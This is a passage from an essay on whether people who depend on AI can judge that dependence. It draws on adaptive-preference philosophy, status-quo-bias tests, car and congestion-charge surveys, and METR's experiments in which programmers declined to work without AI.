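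These accounts give grounds to condemn the girl's exclusion from school, which Elster's and Colburn's do not. They give almost no grounds to object to the translator's use of AI. She is healthy, earns a living and could find other work, and no plausible list of what every human being needs includes writing first drafts. There might be grounds to object if she also let AI choose her friends, settle her quarrels and decide how she votes, because she would then have handed over much of her capacity to plan her own life. A standard of basic flourishing may therefore allow each act of delegation on its own and rule out only the total, when many of the separate losses will already be hard to undo.

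The harder problem for this approach is that many disabled people say their lives go well and that they would not want a cure. An observer who believes that a good life requires a typical body will judge their contentment inconsistent with flourishing and conclude that they have adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled herself, argues that this reasoning is circular. The observer can dismiss what disabled people say only if he already knows that disability makes life worse, but their testimony is some of the best evidence on that question.

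Anyone who dismisses AI users' contentment risks the same circular reasoning. A test can show, without relying on the translator's opinion, that she drafts worse than she did in 2022, but it cannot show that her life is worse as a result. A critic who calls her contentment adaptive because losing the ability to draft is a serious harm has assumed the point in dispute.

Dale Dorsey, who works on theories of well-being, goes further and argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Suppose a wealthy woman with every option open to her preferred, on a whim, to drink dirty water. Her preference would be as bad for her as the same preference would be for a woman who had never seen a tap, because the water is dirty in both cases. On this view, we should assess the translator's situation by asking what she has lost and how much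 it matters, without examining her psychology.

Dorsey is probably right that adaptation does not make a preference bad, but it can make the preference weaker evidence about whether someone is better off. A jury gives less weight to a witness who has something to gain from his story, though the story may be true. The translator gains from disliking work she can no longer afford to do, because it spares her from missing it. That is a reason to look for other evidence about whether she is better off, but not to assume that she is worse off.

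### Defending people who adapt

Bruckner thinks philosophers have been too quick to condemn adaptation, and that many of the preferences they treat like the fox's are fully rational and worth pursuing. A pianist who is not good enough for the concert stage and comes to love teaching has adjusted her wants to her options, and her friends would be right to be glad. Bruckner presumes that such preferences are worth pursuing unless the person rejects them on reflection. If the pianist stands by her love of teaching after thinking it over, it gives her as good a reason to act as any other preference would.

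Endorsement requires more than reflection, because people can reflect and still approve of muddled preferences. It does not require knowing everything relevant about every alternative, which nobody could. To endorse her new arrangement, the translator would have to know what her agency's decision did to her choices, how her drafting has changed and what a month of drafting feels like now, but not what every other career would have been like.

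Some philosophers also object that a very talented person who lowers her hopes to avoid frustration wastes her life, even if she never regrets it. Bruckner rejects this objection, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to worry about a gifted translator that would not apply to a mediocre one.

Calling someone's preference adaptive can sound like telling her that she does not know her own mind. Critics have made this charge of paternalism especially against Nussbaum, whose examples are often poor women in India. They argue that philosophers who treat marginalised people's strongly held preferences as unreliable give officials, who already ignore these people, another excuse to do so.

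The charge that it is insulting to say a person has adapted depends partly on the assumption that anyone who has adapted must be irrational or unfree. Ordinary people do not seem to share that assumption. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often thought she had adapted and tended to regard her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. This suggests that one can say a person has adapted without insulting her, although public opinion cannot settle a philosophical question.

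Khader agrees that adaptation need not mean a loss of autonomy, and she wants outsiders to work with the people concerned to decide what should change. She also warns against mistaking a bargain for adaptation. A woman who eats last and least may want more food as much as anyone does, but give it up to keep the support of her husband's family. The translator may be making a similar bargain when she tells her agency how much she likes the new arrangement.

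Nussbaum replies that a government should make sure people have the capabilities on her list and leave them free not to use them. People may fast, provided that they could eat. In the translator's case, the agency could offer to pay its old rate for drafting during one month a year. Nobody would have to accept, so the offer would respect her present preference while allowing her to form a different one. A ban on machine drafts would be much harder to defend against the charge of paternalism. The offer would still cost money, and some of it might come from colleagues who never wanted to draft again.

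A preference may have been worth preventing even if it is now good for the person who has it. After some years of correcting machine drafts, the translator may have built a life around the work, and going back to writing her own drafts might only make her miserable. Her contentment would then be a good reason to leave her alone, but not to start a new translator on the same course, because the new translator could still learn to draft well and enjoy it.

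### Whether she would also refuse more delegation

The translator may also prefer her arrangement simply because it is the one she has. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a study in which researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their existing service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one at the higher price.

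People's attachment to what they have is not always a mistake. In another experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which is neither rational nor irrational. They are concerned with bias as an error of judgment, in which people think an option is better because it is already in place.

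They designed their test to answer critics of cognitive enhancement, the use of medicine or genetics to make people more intelligent, but it works for anything that can increase or decrease by degrees. To apply it to the translator, suppose a machine drafts 80% of her sentences.

1. Ask her about a small reduction, to 70%. She thinks it would make her working life worse.
2. Ask about a change of the same size in the other direction, to 90%. Suppose she thinks that would be worse too.
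3. Point out what these answers imply. If V(s) is how good her working life is when a machine drafts s per cent of it, she believes that V(70) < V(80) and V(90) < V(80). In other words, 80% is a local optimum, a level from which a small move either way makes things worse.
4. Ask her why. Most levels are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the level that her agency chose for its own reasons happened to be one for her.
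5. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test only shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to meet it. Evolution may already have tuned the quantity, as it has tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption of switching may outweigh the gain, which is a respectable reason for the United States to keep its non-metric units. The change may carry too much risk. Or it may benefit only people who would not otherwise exist, and some ethical theories say we don't owe them that benefit. The translator's best reply is that switching would mean several slow and badly paid weeks. If she had chosen 80% herself after trying other levels, she would have an even better reply, because people who adjust something by trial and error should end up near an optimum.

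Replies that appeal to switching costs can easily exaggerate them, so Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and that doctors can offset it with a therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they ever were. Nobody would add fresh poison to prevent this. If the higher level is good in that case, Bostrom and Ord argue, taking the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

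In the translator's case, the equivalent of the poison is tighter deadlines, which are about to push the machine's share from 80% to 90%. She can keep it at 80% by setting aside two mornings a week to draft unaided. Suppose she thinks this is worth the trouble. A year later the deadlines ease, and if she keeps her mornings the share will fall to 70%. If she would not give them up to get back to 80%, then she considers 70% at least as good, and there is a strong case for starting the mornings now, whatever happens to the deadlines. If she would give them up, her preference for 80% has passed the test. Bostrom and Ord accept that some preferences will pass it. For example, people might sensibly prevent a fall in average height and later prevent a rise, because their clothes, buildings and vehicles suit the heights they have.

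Both tests can expose an attachment to the present level of delegation, but they miss a steady drift towards more. If the translator would happily go to 90%, she has no special attachment to 80% and passes at the second step. She could pass again at 90% and go on to 100%. The claim about losing the will to undo dependence on AI describes a society that welcomes every increase in that dependence, and such a society would never show status quo bias.

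The tests also rely on the person's own sense of better and worse. If adaptation has altered that sense, she will apply the altered version at each step. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people in their story would get used to the therapy, but they doubt that this would matter much in realistic cases. It could matter a great deal with delegation. After a year of drafting two mornings a week, the translator will have recovered some of her skill and perhaps her pleasure in using it, and she may keep the mornings because of that change. Her answer then would be better informed, but it would not prove that she is biased now.

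The tests are also of limited use for judging a large change. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one, so the translator can consistently reject both 0% and 100%. The tests apply equally to her critics. Someone who opposes any further delegation to AI, but would not want less of it than there is today, also needs to explain why today's level happens to be right.

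### Preference inversion

Margondai and colleagues give the most specific account of what it would mean to lose the will to undo a dependence on AI. In preference inversion, the end state of their model, three conditions hold together:

- The person prefers to go on delegating.
- She can no longer do the task unaided to a standard fixed in advance.
- She denies or discounts the loss.

Someone who rationally delegates to AI because it does the task better meets the first condition but not both of the others. A preference for help therefore shows little by itself. For example, some programmers already decline to work without AI, but that meets only the first condition.

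The translator meets the first condition too. Her agency could check the second by giving her a chapter to translate without a machine, to an ordinary deadline, and having two editors mark it alongside chapters she drafted in 2022, without telling them which is which. It could check the third by asking her beforehand how well she expects to do. If she predicts that she will match her old work and falls well short, all three conditions hold. If she predicts a poor result and gets one, she knows what she has lost, and she is a rational delegator as long as she prefers the machine because it does the job better. If she matches her old work, she has kept her skill.

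"Discounts" could mean that someone underestimates how much skill she has lost, which a test can show, or that she knows how much she has lost and gives it little weight. On the second reading, someone who has considered the loss carefully and accepts it would count as inverted, and no one could endorse losing a skill. The definition is more useful if discounting means underestimating the loss, but then it misses resignation. A translator who knows exactly how far her drafting has declined, but stopped minding only because minding was pointless, has a preference much like the fox's.

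The definition also fits newcomers badly. A translator who started in 2026 and has only corrected machine drafts cannot have lost the ability to draft, so strictly speaking she cannot meet the second condition and has no loss to deny. Yet she may depend on the machine more than her older colleague does.

The paper that proposes preference inversion is theoretical. It reports no cases and calls for empirical tests. It predicts that as people delegate more, their unaided performance will hold up fairly well until it reaches a threshold and then fall sharply, while they become much more reluctant to work without the AI. A steady decline would count against the threshold. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because people reach the threshold at different points and averaging their results can make sudden drops look like a gradual decline. Even a clear threshold would support only the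 part of the model about skill. To find preference inversion, researchers would also have to ask people what they think they have lost and compare the answers with their unaided performance.

In the meantime, Margondai and colleagues advise people to be sceptical of their preference for delegating in any area where they have not recently tested themselves without help. The advice is sensible even if the model is wrong. The translator's opinion of drafting is two years out of date, and she could update it by spending an afternoon drafting without help.

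### Questions to put to any case

These questions apply to anyone who depends on AI and says that she is content.

1. What can she no longer do, according to a test and not only to her own account?
2. How close is her own estimate of the loss to the measured one?
3. Which alternatives could she afford when she formed the preference, and which can she afford now?
4. Has she tried both ways of working recently enough to compare them?
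5. Does she keep the preference when she learns how it arose, and do words such as "good work" still mean to her what they used to?
6. Would she welcome still more delegation, and if not, why is the present level the right one?
7. Would she want to stop if everyone around her stopped too?
8. When somebody offers her the old way back at a price she can afford, does she take it?

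## Cars: harms that are seen but judged leniently

Most people know that traffic kills and injures people and pollutes the air. Many of them also depend on cars, because shops, hospitals and jobs are hard to reach without driving. Driving is therefore a good case for testing whether people can see the harms of something they depend on and still judge those harms leniently.

Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023) argue in *Motonormativity* that people suspend their usual moral standards when they think about driving. "Motonormativity" is their word for the shared, largely unconscious assumption behind this, that people travel mainly by car and must continue to do so. To test for it, they had the polling company YouGov survey 2,157 adults in the United Kingdom in October 2016. A random half rated five statements about driving. The rest rated the same statements with a word or two changed to make them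 about other topics, such as smoking or work.

*Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity* (Goddard, 2024) repeated the experiment with 403 adults in the United States. The table shows the three pairs with the widest gaps. The British figures on theft come from Swansea University's *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023), and those on risk come from road.cc.

| Opinion | UK, other version | UK, driving version | US, other version | US, driving version |
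|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't smoke (or drive) in crowded areas where others breathe the fumes | 75% | 17% | 94% | 20% |
| Anyone who works (or drives) has to accept the risk of serious injury | 31% | 61% | 34% | 75% |
| The police should act if someone leaves belongings (or a car) in the street and a thief takes them | 37% | 87% | 54% | 95% |

Americans were also more likely to agree that society must put up with the consequences of driving (28%) than with those of drinking (15%). The remaining pair of statements concerned a delivery driver or a chef who bends safety rules to help the business, and few people in either country excused the driver or the chef. Walker and colleagues suggest that people can see what is wrong with dangerous driving when the driver is unlike them.

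In *Why do cars get a free ride?* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025), 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States rated both versions of each statement, in random order and without being able to go back. On a seven-point scale, they agreed with the statement against smoking in crowded areas 2.15 points more strongly than with the one against driving there. The gap was smallest in the Netherlands (1.77) and largest in the United States (2.42).

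Their other pairs of questions gave mixed results. People held drivers slightly less responsible for harm than operators of dangerous machinery. But they were less fatalistic about road deaths than about deaths from disease, and less willing to spend non-drivers' taxes on drivers than non-cyclists' taxes on cyclists. Someone who was lenient towards cars on one pair was only a little more likely to be lenient on another. People therefore seem to excuse particular things about cars, above all the fumes, rather than favour cars on every question. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their original questions because they expected a difference.

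### What else could explain the gap

Another obvious explanation is that driving is more useful than smoking. A car gets people to work and to hospital, while a cigarette benefits only the smoker. Someone who weighs harms against benefits could therefore accept car fumes and object to smoke without a double standard. Walker and te Brömmelstroet argue that it is reasonable to expect people to minimise the harm to others, however useful driving is to the driver. That is a good reply to someone who would excuse any car journey, but agreeing with the survey statement seems to mean condemning all driving in crowded areas, including important journeys. A statement about driving half a mile to buy milk would have been a fairer test. Nearly a quarter of British car trips are under two miles.

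People who do not drive answered most of the questions much as drivers did. If usefulness explained the whole gap, they should have judged driving much more harshly, because they get less out of it. On the question about fumes, 31.4% of non-drivers agreed that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas, compared with 18.0% of drivers. Personal benefit seems to matter, but even non-drivers were far more tolerant of car fumes than the public is of smoke. Non-drivers also benefit from cars indirectly, through deliveries and lifts from friends, so their answers do not rule out usefulness as the explanation.

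People may also hesitate to say that others "shouldn't" do something they cannot easily avoid. A smoker can walk round the corner to smoke, but a nurse who lives ten miles from her hospital may have no way to get there except by car. If this is why people judge driving leniently, then dependence on cars softens the judgment, as the claim about AI would predict. The softer judgment could still be fair, since it is harsh to blame the nurse for where the hospital is.

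Part of the gap may come from the public becoming much stricter about smoking, which people used to do in offices and on trains. A similar survey in 1960 might have found a smaller gap even if people had thought about cars as they do now. The theft questions have a different weakness, because they are about protecting car owners, not about harm from driving. A car is also worth more than most belongings, and many people have to keep theirs on the street.

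In *Systemic motonormativity*, Sliacan and Cibik object that calling the gap a bias assumes there is an unbiased standard to measure it against. The objection has some force, because the answers show only that people apply different standards to smoke and exhaust. They could be too lenient about exhaust or too strict about smoke. Evidence about how much harm each does would help settle which. The survey also did not ask people how harmful they thought either was.

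The poll gives fairly good evidence that the leniency arises when people judge the harm, rather than from a failure to notice it. Both fumes statements mention that other people have to breathe the fumes, so nobody could have overlooked the harm. Walker and colleagues think people are lenient partly because every living Westerner has known only a world full of cars. That would be generational amnesia, but a one-time poll cannot show that people judged more strictly before cars were common.

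### How a standard moves with the number of cases

Psychologists have observed people's standards shift within a single session. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

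Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as instances of it become rare. It happened even when the researchers told the students that blue dots would become less common, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students. It also happened with less trivial categories. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical studies became rare among 240 research proposals, people acting as ethics reviewers began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have allowed earlier.

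A growing dependence on AI would make its harms more common, so it matters here whether people also narrow a category as its instances become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this once, by raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and people did become less likely to call a dot blue. But that experiment had only 22 usable participants, and Levari and colleagues did not repeat it with faces or research proposals. The evidence that people overlook mild wrongs when wrongs are common is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they find more of them when wrongs are rare.

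Other research supports it indirectly. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found in seven experiments with 3,301 people that they judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing during their daily lives. After 15 days, participants rated these wrongs as less unethical than ones they had not seen before. Hearing about one wrong many times is different from living among many wrongs, but people who depend on a technology are likely to do both.

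Concept change may not be a general law. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search has mostly found the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites experiments in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that it depends on what people have learned from their culture.

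If the effect does work in both directions, judgments can shift in a way that shifting baselines doesn't explain. The fishers in the invented bay lacked information about the past but kept the same rule about when to close it, whereas the students' rule moved even though they saw every dot. An office manager who investigates any letter containing a fact the chatbot invented might, once such letters arrive every day, come to count only the ones that cost a customer money, without forgetting anything. A written definition of a serious error would help her more than a history of the office. She would also have to keep checking letters against it, since the students could not hold their standard steady by trying.

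### Opinion before and after congestion charges

A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a busy part of a city. It reduces the city's dependence on cars only a little, but drivers have to give something up for it, so support for a charge is closer to the will to undo that dependence than an opinion about fumes is.

Stockholm tried a congestion charge from 3 January to 31 July 2006. The Green party had demanded the trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised that there would be no charge. Support for the trial fell between 2004 and 2005 (Access Magazine, 2016), and shortly before it began about two-thirds of people opposed the charge. During the trial, traffic across the boundary of the inner city fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30–50%.

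Opinion quickly turned in favour of the charge. The last poll during the trial put support at 54%, and in a referendum that September 53% of valid votes in the city favoured keeping it. Streetsblog NYC's *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High* (2007) describes a poll of 1,021 people in early 2007, in which 67% approved of the new government's decision to bring the charge back. By 2011 support was around 70%, and no political party wanted to abolish the charge.

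*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that only a small part of the rise in support for the congestion charge came from people seeing it work. Support rose considerably in every group, while beliefs about what the charge did changed little. Residents were also unaware of about three-quarters of the fall in car trips and more than half of the change in their own attitudes. This resembles personal amnesia, except that people lost track of their own opinions.

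Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. It held no trial and had little congestion, and it wanted the money largely for transport investments, according to *Congestion Pricing in Stockholm* (2016). KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging* reports that opinion was still divided a year later. In September 2014 a majority voted against the charge in an advisory referendum, but the city kept it.

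Yet attitudes in Gothenburg had also improved since the charge began, both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who simply paid, according to Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017). In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) surveyed residents by post before and after the start to separate the possible causes. The main cause was status quo bias. None of the improvement came from benefits larger than people had expected.

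Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, similarly concluded from evidence in four cities that people tend to support whatever arrangement is in place. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support fell slightly when Stockholm and Gothenburg later revised their charges, which fits this conclusion. But a revision can also make a charge more expensive, which is reason enough to like it less.

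New York has charged drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025. According to Human Transit's *Your Neighbors Support Car Dependence Less Than You Think*, opponents repeatedly predicted that the charge would devastate a vaguely defined working class. If New Yorkers resemble Swedes, support should grow even among people who have not changed their minds about what the charge does, and many former opponents should forget how strongly they objected. Pollsters would need to question the same people repeatedly to check this, because overall support could rise for several reasons.

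### Attachment to the present can work for either side

People can go from opposing a congestion charge to supporting it without learning anything new. Let v be how much better someone thinks the city is with the charge than without it, and let s be the extra weight she gives to whatever is already in place. She supports the charge before it starts only if v > s, but once it is running she supports it if v > −s. Anyone whose v lies between −s and s will therefore oppose the charge beforehand and support it afterwards, though her view of its merits hasn't changed. In Stockholm, support rose from about one-third to more than two-thirds. If s explained the whole rise, at least a third of residents had a v in this range.

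The referendum does not fit this account perfectly. Stockholm had switched the charge off at the end of July, so the status quo in September was no charge, and a majority still voted to bring it back. After seven months, people may already have come to see the charge as normal. Or the trial may have persuaded some of them that the charge was a good idea.

The calculation suggests that dependence on AI can survive even if most people see no great merit in it. In an office that has used a chatbot for two years, s favours the chatbot, and a clerk who thinks the two ways of working are about equally good will vote to keep it. If the office worked without the chatbot for long enough, s would favour working without it, and the same clerk would vote against bringing it back. In either case, her vote is weak evidence about which way of working is better. The reversal test could help show whether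 she is attached to the present level of delegation, but the Swedish surveys have the advantage of recording people's opinions before and after a real change.

Critics of AI dependence who dismiss contentment with chatbots as mere habit cannot treat contentment with a congestion charge as proof that the charge is good. Residents who do not realise that they have changed their minds have not examined how they came to approve, so their approval does not amount to endorsement. The better argument for Stockholm's charge is that traffic and congestion fell, which people can check without asking anyone how they feel.

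### What trial periods can and cannot do

A trial lets people judge a change after living with it, when they are less attached to the old arrangement. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* contrasts Stockholm with Edinburgh, where voters clearly rejected a charge they had never experienced. The two cities also differed in other ways, and Gothenburg shows that experience does not guarantee a majority. Still, holding the vote before a trial gives the existing arrangement an advantage unrelated to its merits.

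Walker and te Brömmelstroet found that people underestimate how many others want change. In the United States, 66% of respondents thought they supported travel without cars more than other people in their area did, and only 8% thought they supported it less. The sample was not representative, and people may flatter themselves, but so many people cannot all be more supportive than their neighbours. The researchers recommend street experiments, in which a city temporarily changes how people may use a street. A trial could reveal this hidden support, and would be especially useful in a collective trap because everyone would stop at the same time.

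An office could run a trial of working without AI. The trial would have to last months, because a single day mostly measures how unpleasant it is to switch. Drivers in Stockholm could take a bus on the first morning, but a clerk who has lost her skill needs practice before she can tell what working without AI is like. The whole office would have to take part, with lower daily targets while people relearned the work. Before starting, the manager should write down which results would count as success, such as the number of errors and complaints, so that the trial isn't judged by whether people got used to the new arrangement.

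Trials can also entrench a dependence. If a firm gives everyone a chatbot for a six-month pilot and then asks whether they want to keep it, the attachment they have formed will favour keeping it. The firm could partly correct for this by following Stockholm's sequence, which was to end the trial, return to the old arrangement for some weeks and then hold the vote. People who have recently lived with both arrangements can compare them better, though they will still prefer whichever they find familiar.

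Imposing a trial also has a democratic drawback. In Stockholm, the mayor's party broke a promise by imposing the trial on a public that did not want it. The later vote gave residents the power to end the charge. Without such a vote, a trial would amount to making a decision and waiting for people to get used to it.

### How to ask paired questions about AI

Researchers could adapt the motonormativity survey to find out whether people judge harms more leniently when AI causes them. Each respondent should see only one version of a statement, chosen at random, so that nobody notices the comparison and tries to be consistent. These two pairs would be a start:

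- **Lost skill.** "An accountant who can no longer check a set of accounts without help from *AI* should have to retrain." The other version replaces "AI" with "a colleague".
- **Error.** "If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a mistake by *an AI system*, the customer should accept that mistakes happen." The other version replaces "an AI system" with "a member of staff".

Both pairs avoid the main weakness of the comparison between driving and smoking, because help with the accounts is useful whoever gives it and the customer loses the same loan in either case. Some differences would remain, since respondents may think, for instance, that an AI system repeats its mistakes across thousands of customers, or that it is always available to help the accountant when a colleague might be on holiday. Researchers could ask a separate group how useful, harmful and avoidable each version seems,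 and drop any pair whose versions the group does not consider similar. They should also include statements on which they expect no gap or a gap against AI, since a survey with only promising questions will exaggerate the pattern.

Respondents may well judge AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's at first, because many people distrust AI. Repeating the same questions every year would then be more informative than any single result. If standards adapt to dependence, the harshness should fade and eventually turn into leniency, and it should fade fastest in the occupations that come to rely on AI most. Researchers should also ask respondents what they would give up to reduce the harm, for example, whether they would pay a higher fee to a bank that checks every refusal by hand. Otherwise the survey, like those about cars, would measure how people judge the harm but not their will to undo the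 dependence.

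## Programmers who decline to work without AI

People who say in a survey what they would give up to reduce a dependence don't have to give it up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, came closer to a real test when it paid programmers to do about half of a set of tasks without AI, but enough of them objected to make the results unreliable.

### How the experiment lost its comparison group

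METR ran its first experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on open-source projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. On average, the programmers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on 143 repositories (a repository holds the code for one project) and submitted more than 800 tasks. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR randomly assigned it to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The programmers then recorded how long it took.

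During 2025, many open-source programmers started using agents, AI systems that can edit files and run programs by themselves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* how this undermined the comparison. More programmers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, so METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants. Of those asked, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Some also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to "AI disallowed", and one finished none of these tasks.

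The table shows how much AI changed the time per task. The intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

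Both later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and by more than these estimates, because the missing tasks were the ones where programmers expected AI to help most.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to half an hour each. Across all ten tasks, it would save 5.9 hours out of 20, or about 30%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%.

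The absence of the keenest AI users pushes the estimate in the same direction. METR judged that only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing, which limits the error. It also found the recorded times unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

Fifty-seven programmers took part when METR tried to repeat its study, and most of the evidence about reluctance comes from people who had agreed to do some of their work without AI. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) therefore overstates the case in reporting that METR could not repeat the study because programmers refused to take part.

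### What the refusals show

These programmers preferred to delegate to AI, but the experiment provides little evidence of preference inversion. Participants could still finish tasks without AI, and METR did not ask them to estimate how much skill they had lost.

The simplest explanation for their reluctance is that the tools had become much better. Someone who can finish a job in two hours has a good reason not to spend 20 on it. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that programmers were refusing mainly because they expected AI to help them more. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times as valuable for March 2025, judged in retrospect, and twice as valuable for March 2026.

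The first experiment is a reason to be cautious about such answers. In early 2025, programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. If one of them had refused to work without AI because that would be slower, she would have been sincere but wrong. A programmer who gave the same reason a year later was probably right, but her confidence was no better as evidence that AI saved her time.

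People may still overstate their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The tools have very likely improved, but perhaps by less than their users think.

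The programmers in 2025 misjudged how fast they worked with AI. This does not show that they misjudged how well they could work without it, an error that would suggest preference inversion.

One programmer explained avoiding some tasks by saying that doing too much the old-fashioned way was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The car's greater speed is enough to explain this preference, but adaptation may also contribute. The distance is the same as it was before Uber existed, yet walking it may feel worse because the passenger now compares it with a car ride, or because she is out of practice and walks more slowly.

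Having programmers work by hand again would distinguish these possibilities. If a programmer's skill has declined, she will take longer over a task than she did in early 2025. If only her standard has shifted, she will be as fast as before but find the work more tedious, and the tedium should ease after a few weeks. If neither has changed, she will work as quickly and contentedly as before, and simply prefer a better tool. The ten programmers who took part in both experiments would be good first subjects, although they chose different tasks each time.

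Some people also enjoy working with AI. A programmer from the first experiment, invited to join the second, was torn between wanting to help with the research and liking AI too much to give it up. Someone can have that preference without having lost or forgotten anything.

A collective trap is a less likely explanation here than it would be in an office. METR paid programmers by the hour for work they had chosen themselves, so working slowly did not reduce their pay. But nobody asked them whether they would agree to work without AI if all other programmers did the same.

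Money probably explains some of the reluctance. METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, and thinks the cut contributed to the refusals. Because the pay fell while the tools improved, the experiment cannot separate their effects. METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly assigning programmers different rates. If nearly everyone accepted at $150, the refusals would look like ordinary bargaining over an unpleasant job. If many still declined at several times that rate, the extra hours alone would be a less likely explanation.

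In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. Someone who kept the full value of their work, and thought AI made it 1.4 times as valuable, would expect to lose about the same share without the tools (1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 0.29). The survey's three measures of value had medians between 1.4 and 2, so by this calculation respondents were not offering more than they thought the tools were worth. But employees keep only part of the value they produce, so some of the 29% could reflect attachment to the tools or fear of falling behind colleagues.

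METR considers this evidence weak. An AI model estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and the answers varied enormously, with some people offering more than their estimated pay. METR suggests that a future survey should take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. Researchers could ask the same people for their price again at the end of the month, when they had recent experience of working with and without AI.

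### When nobody works unaided

Even if each programmer's refusal to work without AI is sensible, together the refusals keep researchers from learning how people perform without it. Researchers need that information to measure what AI adds and to find out whether people are losing skill. Once nobody will work unaided, experiments can't show whether programmers are much better off or much worse at their craft. METR expects these trials to become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI keeps growing.

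The problem also arises outside programming. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects people's performance, in fields that included biology, medicine and cybersecurity. The recurring difficulties included "shifting baselines", which here refers to the conditions that researchers compare, not to people's standards. When AI is part of everyday work, researchers find it hard to define a normal day without it or to stop the comparison group from using it.

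Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a newer AI system with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it doesn't show how either group compares with people working without it.

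In principle, researchers could link such comparisons into a chain. If each generation of tools makes people r times as fast as the one before, the total gain after n generations is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The first link has to come from a study that includes unaided work, and METR's first experiment could supply it. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, so r₁ would be 1/1.19, or about 0.84. But each study uses different people and tasks, and errors in the links multiply. If every link were 20% too high, a chain of four would overstate the gain by a factor of about two.

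Even a perfect chain would compare future programmers using AI with the unaided programmers of 2025, so it could not show how well the future programmers would work without AI. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand and five with AI, so that AI doubles a programmer's speed. Some years later it still takes five hours with AI, but programmers are out of practice and need 15 hours by hand. A new experiment would find that AI triples their speed, although the tool is no better. The increase from double to triple would be due to the programmers' loss of skill, and only a record of the earlier times by hand would reveal this.

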